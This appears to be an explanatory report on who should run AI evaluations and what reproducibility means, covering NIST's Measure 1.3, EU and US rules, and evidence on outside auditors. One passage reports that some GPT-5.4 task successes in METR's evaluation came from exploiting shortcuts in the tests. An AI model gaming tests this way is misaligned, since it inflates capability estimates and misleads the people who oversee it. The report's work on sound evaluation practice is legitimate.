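# Independent and Reproducible AI Evaluation: Who Should Run It, and What a Clean-Checkout Run Proves

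## What do "independent" and "reproducible" mean for an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system that yields a score or a finding. It might count how many exam questions a language model answers correctly, or record whether a model will help a stranger break into a computer network. Developers use the results to advertise their models and to decide whether they are safe to release, so the people who gain most from a good score are often the people who ran the test. One way to check a result is to have someone who did not build the system run the evaluation, which is roughly what people mean by an independent evaluation. Another is to have someone who did not run the original evaluation try to get the same result from what the original team published. If they can, the result is reproducible.

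The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reserves "evaluation" for a particular test or measurement, and "assessment" for a broader judgement that may also draw on documents, interviews and a review of how a company works. Most other terms are less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

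### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether it can trust a language model with questions about drug interactions. A small team writes 1,000 multiple-choice questions, gives them to the model, counts the right answers and publishes one sentence: "The model answers 76% of drug-interaction questions correctly." That result depends on seven things, and someone made choices about each.

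The task set comes first. The team chose 900 questions about common drugs and 100 about rare ones. It made them multiple choice, although nurses do not ask questions that way, to avoid a difficulty that *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls the Key Problem. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the very models under test.

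A reproducible evaluation also has to identify the exact version of the model, because a company can change the model behind a product name. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, gives the exact identifier used to access each model. Some identifiers include a date, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but others, such as "gemini-2.5-pro", do not, so a later reader cannot tell from the name alone whether the model is still the same.

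The harness is the software that gives the tasks to the model, supplies its tools, limits its budget, and collects and scores its answers. For the hospital's test it could be a short script that reads a question, wraps it in some instructions, sends it off and stores the reply. For a model that works through a long task by itself, the harness also handles memory, retries and access to other programs. (OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for the structure around the model, and lists scoring separately.)

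Even the layout of a question can change a model's score. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used harness, tried two common layouts on ARC, a set of school science questions. In one, the harness checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. In the other, the model is given lettered options and picks a letter. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 50.1% with the first layout and 72.4% with the second. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Testers' effort to find the prompts, tools and budget that bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

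The team must also choose the sampling settings. A language model writes by drawing each next fragment of text from a range of probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less probable ones. With most settings, the same question can get different answers each time, so the team must decide how many times to ask it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the complete record of an attempt a transcript. *Check The Scoreboard* discloses that all its results come from one run. The number of runs matters when models have similar scores. Biderman and colleagues reprint two charts of the same models on the same hard science test, one from a single run and one from ten runs with margins of error, and the charts support very different conclusions about which model is ahead.

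The scorer turns replies into marks. If the model answers "B, unless the patient takes warfarin, in which case C", the scorer needs a rule for whether that counts as a B. For free-text answers, the team might use human experts or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Scoring decisions can affect the result more than any other part of the evaluation. OpenAI reports that METR, an outside evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate without those successes fell to about 6 hours.

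Someone then has to combine the marks into one score, and there is more than one valid way to do it. Suppose the model gets 720 of the 900 common-drug questions right and 40 of the 100 rare-drug ones. Averaging over questions gives (720 + 40) / 1,000, or 76%, while averaging over the two subjects gives (80% + 40%) / 2, or 60%. The official script for MMLU, a well-known test with 57 subjects, averages over questions. Biderman and colleagues report that the choice of method changes MMLU results by several percentage points and that papers often omit which one they used.

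The last step is the written claim, which can stay close to the measurement ("76% of these questions, in this format, at one attempt each") or go beyond it ("ready for use on wards"). OpenAI recommends that a report state which kind of claim its set-up can support: what a system can do when testers push for its best performance, how systems compare under equal conditions, or how well safeguards hold up against attack. A score from a set-up that doesn't push for best performance may serve for a comparison, but it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

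### First, second and third parties

People usually describe who ran a test by numbering the parties, but there are two numbering schemes. The older one comes from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies, defines a first-party activity as one that the product's provider performs. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Control matters more than employment, so an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first party.

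People who audit AI systems mostly go by contract instead. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, first-party audits are the work of internal teams, second-party audits the work of contractors, and third-party audits the work of people with no contractual relationship to the company. *FLARE-AI* (2026), on reporting flaws in AI systems, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) number the parties in the same way. The schemes agree at the two ends and clash in the middle:

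| Who runs the test | ISO/IEC | *Who Audits the Auditors?* |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant whom the developer pays and controls | First party | Second party |
| A testing firm that the developer pays but does not control | Third party | Second party |
| A regulator acting for consumers | Second party | Third party |
| A university team with no contract | Third party | Third party |

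These labels have already caused a public dispute. Two researchers working as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, published an audit of its software. The company marketed the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Members of the research community where the paper appeared objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The label was wrong under the contract scheme. Under the ISO scheme, the answer depends on whether the company controlled the auditors, which is hard to rule out when its employees helped write the paper.

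From here on, "third-party assessor" means any person or body, paid or unpaid, that assesses a system from outside the organisation that developed it. "Internal non-developer assessor" means one of the developer's employees who assesses the system but did not build it. NIST calls the employees who did build it "front-line developers".

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, so an outside assessor is not necessarily independent. It treats impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, as a separate quality. A campaigner who detests a company may be independent of it but not impartial. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets further requirements for AI. Independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and findings, and to publish, without undue influence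 from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

An institute can take part in an evaluation without meeting that definition. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks for an international test of AI agents in 2025, and its staff co-authored the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the test, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

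### Repetition, reproduction and replication

In a repetition, the hospital's team runs its own test again with the same set-up. In a reproduction, someone outside the team uses the team's questions, code and settings and gets the same score. In a replication, the outsider writes new code or new questions to test the same claim.

These senses come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) says that a different team reproduces a result by using the original team's artefacts, and replicates it by using artefacts it develops completely independently. Artefacts are the code, data, settings, logs and model identifiers that a team releases with a result. This report uses "replicate" slightly more loosely than the ACM does, because a replication here may keep either the original questions or the original code, as long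 as the other is new.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) bases the distinction on whether the data are new, and less on who does the work. It defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as consistent results across studies that have each obtained their own data. If the hospital's team wrote 1,000 fresh questions and tested the model again, it would be attempting a replication by this definition but not by the ACM's, which requires a different team.

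The words "reproducible" and "replicable" can also be confusing in older papers. Barba (2018) found that some fields treat them as synonyms and others use them in opposite senses. The ACM swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020 to match broader scientific usage.

Calling two results "the same" also requires a tolerance for how much they may differ. The National Academies expect many reproductions to agree almost to the last binary digit, which makes sense when a second researcher reruns a calculation on stored data. Rerunning an AI evaluation usually produces new data, because the code puts the questions to the model again and the model may answer differently. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, adopt the National Academies' definition for AI and address this problem by asking evaluators to release the recorded outputs of any step that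 chance affects. Another researcher can then rescore the old answers exactly, and separately collect new ones to see how close they come. The standard in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) is a better fit for comparing new answers with old ones, because it requires agreement only within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, with no difference large enough to change the main claims.

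### A clean checkout

Evaluation teams usually keep their code in a repository, which records every change and can restore any earlier version. A clean checkout is a fresh copy of a stated version of that code, on a machine with no files or settings left over from the team. Someone outside the team copies ("clones") the repository, installs the other software it lists, and runs one command, which produces a score if everything works.

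The machine has to be clean because authors' computers accumulate changes that nobody remembers making. Someone on the hospital's team may have corrected 12 questions by hand and never uploaded the new file. The run then gives 76% on her laptop, but on a stranger's machine it stops with an error or, worse, finishes with 75% and no warning. sysartifacts, a guidance site for researchers in computer systems, lists not testing on a clean set-up among the reasons why artefacts miss the badges that reviewers award.

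Paskov and colleagues use a separate term, portability, for how easily different institutions can run an evaluation on their own machines. A clean checkout mainly tests portability. It doesn't have to involve an outsider, and if one of the evaluation's authors does it on a new laptop, the result is still a repetition.

### Four cases

Independence is a property of the people who run an evaluation, and reproducibility is a property of its result, so one can change without the other. If the model's developer hires the hospital team's lead tester, her next evaluation of its models will not be independent, but the old result will be as reproducible as before because the questions and code are unchanged and still available. If the developer instead withdraws the model, nobody can collect new answers to compare with the old score, even if the testers remain independent of the company. Four invented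 versions of the drug test show what a reader gains from each property.

In a hypothetical example, some university pharmacists evaluate a model without taking money from its developer, and they buy access at the ordinary price. They publish their questions, code, settings and transcripts along with a score of 76%. A hospital technician then runs the evaluation from a clean checkout and gets 75%. This evaluation is independent and reproducible. A reader can reasonably believe that the set-up gives about this score and that nobody with a stake in the score chose the set-up. She can also read the questions to judge whether they resemble what nurses ask, but she has to trust that they weren't in the model's training data.

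A public institute with its own budget writes a held-out test, keeping the questions secret so that no developer can train on them. It publishes a two-page summary with a score of 61%. This evaluation is independent but not reproducible. A reader has reason to believe that the developer did not shape the score, but she cannot check for mistakes in the scorer or badly worded questions, so she has to trust the institute's competence.

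If the developer's own engineers write a test and publish all of it, and anyone who runs the code gets 76%, the evaluation is reproducible but not independent. A reader has reason to believe the number and can inspect every choice in the final version, but she can't see the choices the engineers discarded. They may have tried five layouts and three sets of questions and kept the most flattering, and Biderman and colleagues describe real pressure on developers to do this. The engineers' repository is better for a reader worried mainly about mistakes, but one worried mainly about bias should prefer the institute's two pages.

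Finally, a launch announcement claims "91% on our internal drug-safety test" but gives no questions, code or model version. This result is neither independent nor reproducible. Readers can conclude only that the company was willing to make the claim publicly, and they must take the rest on trust, including what the test contained. Biderman and colleagues point out that for a model a company never releases, such numbers are the only ones that exist.

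## What do NIST and the law say about who should assess?

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. It divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists numbered outcomes under each. Measure 1.3 covers who should take part in assessments. A company can meet the first of its two sentences without letting any outsider see its system.

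### The wording of Measure 1.3

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that "regular assessments and updates" involve internal experts who "did not serve as front-line developers for the system", "independent assessors", or both. The organisation should also consult others "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance": experts in the field where the system will work, its users, people outside the team that built or deployed it, and the communities it affects.

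NIST's Measure 1.3 does not require third-party evaluation. It calls for internal assessors who are not the system's developers "and/or" independent assessors, so employees from another team are enough. NIST repeats the "and/or" when it explains the item in its Playbook, the framework's online companion, so the wording is unlikely to be a mistake.

"Front-line developer" is harder to define, and NIST doesn't define it. An engineer who trained the model is clearly one. It is less clear whether the term covers a contractor who wrote its training examples or a manager who set the engineers' deadlines. The words "for the system" narrow the exclusion, since an engineer who built last year's model may be free to assess this year's. A head of sales who knows the product well could also qualify as an assessor, despite having a larger stake in the launch than most engineers. The wording excludes people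 for the work they did, regardless of what they stand to gain from the result. This helps because builders tend to test for the failures they have already thought of. It does much less about conflicts of interest, although NIST mentions in the same document that independent review can mitigate them.

NIST also asks only that these people be "involved". They don't have to lead the assessment, choose the tests or hold a veto. Someone who reads the results and comments on them at a meeting is arguably involved.

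NIST expects organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly while they are in use, so a single check before launch falls short. It does not define "regular", however, and each organisation decides how often to hold reviews. The Playbook's notes on the neighbouring Measure 1.2 suggest basing the frequency on changes in the setting where people use the system and on drift in its data or in the model. A yearly review might be enough for a model that stays the same, but if the developer updates the model every month, it would leave most versions unreviewed by anyone outside the team.

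It's also unclear whether assessors should examine the AI system or the tests used on it. Measure 1 is about choosing suitable methods and metrics, and under Measure 1.2, organisations should keep those metrics under review. The "assessments and updates" in 1.3 could therefore be of the tests. But NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, refers to "regular assessments of AI systems", so the system is included. An organisation would do well to assess both, because a newcomer who only reruns the builders' test will miss whatever the builders left out of it.

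Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is prepared to accept, and in Measure 1.3 it qualifies only the second sentence. An organisation that follows the measure therefore needs a non-developer or an independent assessor whatever its risk tolerance. Its duty to consult users, experts and affected communities varies with its tolerance, which it sets for itself, so a company that accepts a lot of risk could decide that it needs to consult nobody. The main check on this is that NIST asks organisations to document their tolerance. A company that has documented almost no tolerance for harm to patients will struggle to justify not consulting nurses.

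### What the Playbook adds

The Playbook's suggested actions for Measure 1.3 add much of the detail missing from the text. One is to use separate testing teams, "to enable independent decisions and course-correction". The organisation should already have set up these teams under the Govern function, so that testing isn't left to whoever is available.

NIST also suggests that organisations examine what incentives their testing processes give people to identify risks. Suppose a tester finds a serious fault a week before launch. If delaying the launch costs her a bonus or annoys the manager who writes her appraisal, she has a reason to look less hard next time, even if she did not work on the model's code.

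NIST also suggests assessing the "independence and stature" of testers and of the people who oversee them, and checking that they have enough resources. Stature means standing within the organisation. A junior tester can be fully independent of the engineers and still be unable to persuade anyone to postpone a release. Resources matter because evaluations cost money, especially when testers repeat them.

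Most of the other suggestions involve people outside the organisation. Organisations should test prototypes with users early and often, and check whether their channels for outside feedback work. They can also document who had authority over what, and how far the people the system affects can test it themselves.

### The banking rule behind it

The Playbook's references for Measure 1.3 include two older documents on independent checking, the engineering standard IEEE 1012 and SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter to bank supervisors. Banks use "model" in an older sense that includes formulas for estimating how likely a borrower is to default. A bad formula can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. SR 11-7 advised banks to have models validated by people who had neither developed nor used them and had no stake in whether they passed.

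The central idea of the SR 11-7 letter was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed and objective people who can get a model changed. This depended on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. The letter named stature within the bank as one source of influence, and the Playbook's advice on incentives and stature closely follows the letter. But SR 11-7 also accepted insiders, as NIST later did. The critics could all be bank employees, and developers could do some of the validation work themselves if an independent party reviewed it.

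On 17 April 2026 three bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge. Critics should still have expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing to bring about change. The guidance puts less weight on their place in the organization, stating that the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

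This is partly right, because a separate department of weak reviewers will find very little. But a standard based on rigour alone would be harder to verify. An outsider can quickly check an organisation chart to see whether the reviewers are separate, but has to see the review itself to judge its rigour.

The regulators also say the guidance is not enforceable. A bank that ignores it will face no supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". The Playbook still cites a withdrawn letter whose replacement doesn't cover language models. For those, the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, has a separate framework for its examiners. It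 covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence" and includes a section on internal audit and independent challenge.

### A company of 40 people

Suppose a company of 40 people sells a model that checks hospital patients' prescriptions for dangerous interactions. Fourteen engineers built it. A new version is nearly ready, and the chief executive wants to follow Measure 1.3 in deciding which of seven candidates may sign it off.

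| Candidate | Does the wording allow it? | What the Playbook's advice brings up |
|---|---|---|
| The lead engineer | No | He would be judging his own work |
| The tester whose scores the engineers used to choose between versions | Unclear | She would be relying on her own test questions |
| An engineer who built the previous version and now works on billing | Probably | He may defend design choices that the new version inherited |
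| The head of sales | Arguably | He promised three hospitals a launch in March |
| The security engineer | Yes | She reports to the technical director who led the build |
| The staff pharmacist | Yes, unless she wrote training examples | She can judge the answers but has never run an evaluation |
| An outside consultant | Yes, if independent | The company would choose and pay him |

The security engineer is the best choice inside the company, but only if the chief executive first arranges for her to report to a board member for this job instead of the technical director. She also needs a few weeks free of other work, a budget for running the tests several times, and a written promise that a delay won't affect her pay. The pharmacist can work with her by writing questions the engineers have never seen and checking the answers. The existing tester can explain how the harness works but shouldn't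 decide whether the model passes.

Neither of them has to give the final approval, though. Measure 1.3 is about involvement in assessments and does not mention sign-off. Under another NIST outcome, Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for risk decisions. The chief executive can therefore sign after reviewing the security engineer's findings. If she launches against their advice, she should record why.

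She still has to decide whom to consult. The company sells to hospitals and has presumably written down a low tolerance for harm to patients, so it would be hard to justify leaving out the nurses and pharmacists who will use the model. The company could do without an outside consultant, but that would be a weak arrangement for an important release. Almost everyone in a company this small owns shares or depends on the product for a job, and the security engineer's new reporting line doesn't change that.

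### A voluntary framework under revision

The chief executive could also ignore Measure 1.3. The framework and the Playbook are voluntary, and NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may use some categories and leave out others, so a company can truthfully say that it uses the framework even if only developers take part in its assessments.

State law can give the framework some legal weight. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review may avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or a comparable framework. This gives companies a reason to follow NIST's advice, but it doesn't legally require them to follow Measure 1.3.

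NIST is also rewriting the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes have little to do with who assesses, although one suggestion in the Playbook's entry for Measure 1.3, on evaluating a "demographically diverse internal team", seems unlikely to remain.

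On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump has instructed government agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new title probably reflects a change of vocabulary rather than a narrower subject. The draft keeps the same four functions. Until NIST issues a final version, the 2023 wording of Measure 1.3 is the one to use, and any contract that cites it should name the version.

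### Firmer rules

Other rules in Europe and the United States go further than NIST, at least on paper. The table compares who must do the assessment, who picks the assessor, and whether the rule is binding. A notified body is a testing organisation that an EU government has approved to check products before sale.

| Rule | Who must assess | Who chooses the assessor | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
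| NIST's Measure 1.3 | A non-developer employee or an independent assessor | The organisation | No |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer and, with exceptions, independent external evaluators | The developer | Companies commit to it by signing |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The provider | No outside assessor needed | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and regulated products | A notified body | Usually the provider | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
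| White House accord | An independent external auditor, who checks the company's controls | The company | No |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, which must disclose any third party's role | The developer | Yes |
| New York City's hiring law | An independent auditor | Usually the employer or the software's vendor | Yes |

In every row that requires an outsider, the company being assessed or one of its business partners usually chooses that outsider. Assessors know that a company that can choose among them has some reason to prefer a lenient one.

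### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It does not require developers to use outside evaluators.

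The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds that requirement. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

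Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company is exempt if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model on the risk in question. It is also exempt if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

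Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Requiring a full external evaluation for every minor update would use up the time of the few qualified evaluators, and a company may be unable to find one. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, and the comparison with an older model rests largely on the developer's own measurements. An outsider might be most useful for checking that comparison. As a safeguard, the company must justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

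Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, regardless of what the developer chooses. It can do this if the information it has received is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, but such an evaluation is not a routine step before release.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by use. Its list includes software that ranks job applicants, scores people's credit or marks exams. For most uses on the list, the provider assesses its own system against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies, without an outside assessor. NIST's voluntary framework prefers an assessor who didn't build the system, but the Act, which is binding, has no equivalent preference.

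Biometric systems, such as those for recognising faces, come under a stricter rule. If the provider has fully applied official European technical standards, it may either do the assessment itself or use a notified body. If it hasn't, or if no such standards exist, it must use a notified body. The provider normally chooses which notified body to use, but for systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority acts as the notified body.

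AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, generally goes through the same approval process as the rest of the product. This rule would probably apply to the 40-person company if it sold its model in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions can be a medical device, and EU law requires a notified body to assess most software that guides treatment. So the security engineer's report would satisfy NIST but would not be enough for the company to sell the product in Europe.

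In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised to put "robust internal controls" in place and to partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls were working. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

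The external auditor assesses the company's controls, which need not involve testing the model. If a company requires its security team to test each model before release, an auditor could confirm that the team ran the tests and filed the results, but would not have to run any tests or judge whether the team's tests were good. This is an assessment in the wider sense, and it could be valuable because it would catch a company that skipped its own checks. But it would not give the public a second measurement of what the model can do.

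The reports also go to a board committee, whose members owe their duties to the company. The phrase "partner with" lets the company choose its auditor. This is normal in financial auditing, where the law also sets rules on conflicts of interest and has a regulator enforce them.

The White House has so far announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump planned to appoint someone to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, although the commitment assigns the checking to auditors, not competitors. The accord's text leaves open whether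 the steps could later become law.

Trump also justified relying on the companies by saying that frontier models are complex and that it is "very hard" for somebody to come in and examine them. The difficulty is real, but the government already does some of this work. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed so it can see what a model can do without them.

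In August 2026 the major AI companies agreed to another voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish it, so the public can't see which models it covers or what thresholds it sets, or check whether either side is complying. The assessor is a government body rather than a firm that the developer pays, which removes one conflict of interest, but the developer can still withdraw its cooperation.

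### State laws and bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied to the largest developers since January 2026. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law only requires developers to disclose third-party involvement, so a company can comply by reporting that there was none.

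An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish how they manage risk.

Disclosure is easier to require by law than an audit, because nobody has to define a good assessment first. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls for independent assessment from industry leaders and advocates, and suggests that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest. But it also warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A law that requires audits before anyone has settled what they should contain might produce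 many certificates without adding much knowledge about the systems being assessed.

Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. An auditor who helped develop the software, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, does not count as independent. This exclusion is much firmer than Measure 1.3's. The audit is also much easier to specify, because the auditor mainly compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

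*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, describes three major proposals on frontier AI that were under discussion in Congress at the start of December 2026. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so developers would no longer choose their assessors. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start.

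## What evidence is there that outside assessors do better than the builders?

Rules that call for outside assessors are based on the assumption that outsiders will find things the builders miss or leave out. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by having insiders and outsiders evaluate the same AI systems and comparing both sets of results with the truth. The case for outsiders rests instead on an argument about how builders go wrong, studies from other industries, and a few AI cases in which an outsider reached a different answer. This is good evidence against leaving the final decision to builders, but weaker evidence for outsiders in general, because some of the worst testing described below came from outside firms that the tested company had hired.

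### Four ways builders' tests mislead

The first problem is that developers have a stake in the result, which can distort a test even if nobody lies. Suppose the developer of a drug-advice model gets a disappointing score a week before launch. Its engineers check the scorer for mistakes and find some, because most scorers have a few. They wouldn't have checked if the score had been excellent. Each correction is right, but they look only for mistakes that lowered the score, which biases the result upward. The bias can also run the other way. A developer testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon would prefer a low score, and has less reason to ask why the model failed.

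Builders also have blind spots, because the assumptions behind a system tend to end up in its test. If the engineers assumed nurses would spell drug names correctly, they used only correct spellings to train and test the model. The model may fail on a misspelling such as "metoprolo", and repeating the same test won't reveal that failure.

Another problem is tuning to the test. Engineers change the model, run the test, and keep the change if the score goes up. After 40 rounds, the model suits those 1,000 questions better than it suits drug questions in general. This can happen even if the engineers never train the model on the questions.

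Finally, a developer can run many tests and report only the best result. Suppose it has several equally good versions of its model, each of which would get 76% of all possible drug questions right. It tests each version on a separate random batch of questions and publishes the top score. The standard error measures how much each score typically varies by chance. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions, which is about 4.3 percentage points for 100 questions and 1.35 for 1,000. On average, the best of ten scores is about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, and the best of 27 is about 2 standard errors above it.

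| Versions tested | Expected top score with 100 questions each | Expected top score with 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 78% | 77% |
| 10 | 82% | 78% |
| 27 | 84% | 79% |

The winning version is no better than the others, and on fresh questions it would average 76% again. A reader who sees only "84%" can't tell whether it was the developer's first attempt or the best of 27. Picking the best score inflates the result less if every version faces the same questions, because an easy batch then raises all the scores. In practice the versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real, but readers can't tell how much from the published score.

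### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on outside checking tested pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant hires and pays. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants.

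The existing rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

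The researchers picked about half the plants at random for a new scheme and left the rest as they were. The new scheme changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
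- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more, and the least accurate quarter earned less.

Under the old scheme, 29% of audits falsely reported a plant's pollution as below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to do this. Plants in the new scheme also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old scheme about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

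Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not come from recruiting auditors who were more honest.

The trial has limits as evidence about AI. Both groups used outside auditors, so it compared two ways of organising outsiders, not outsiders with insiders. The researchers also made all four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, however often someone repeated their readings. Repeat visits worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney a few days later. A trustworthy second measurement of what an AI system can do is often harder to get.

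Even so, the old Gujarat system looks uncomfortably like the EU Code of Practice and the White House accord, under which the developer picks its outside assessor. AI evaluators may have more of a public reputation to lose than a cheap local audit firm. METR, for example, also avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to models and free usage.

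### Credit ratings and drug trials

Duflo and colleagues also cite two studies of credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team. This is some evidence that assessors within the same company can do better when they are less involved in sales.

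*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The estimate for results about harms was too uncertain to show a difference.

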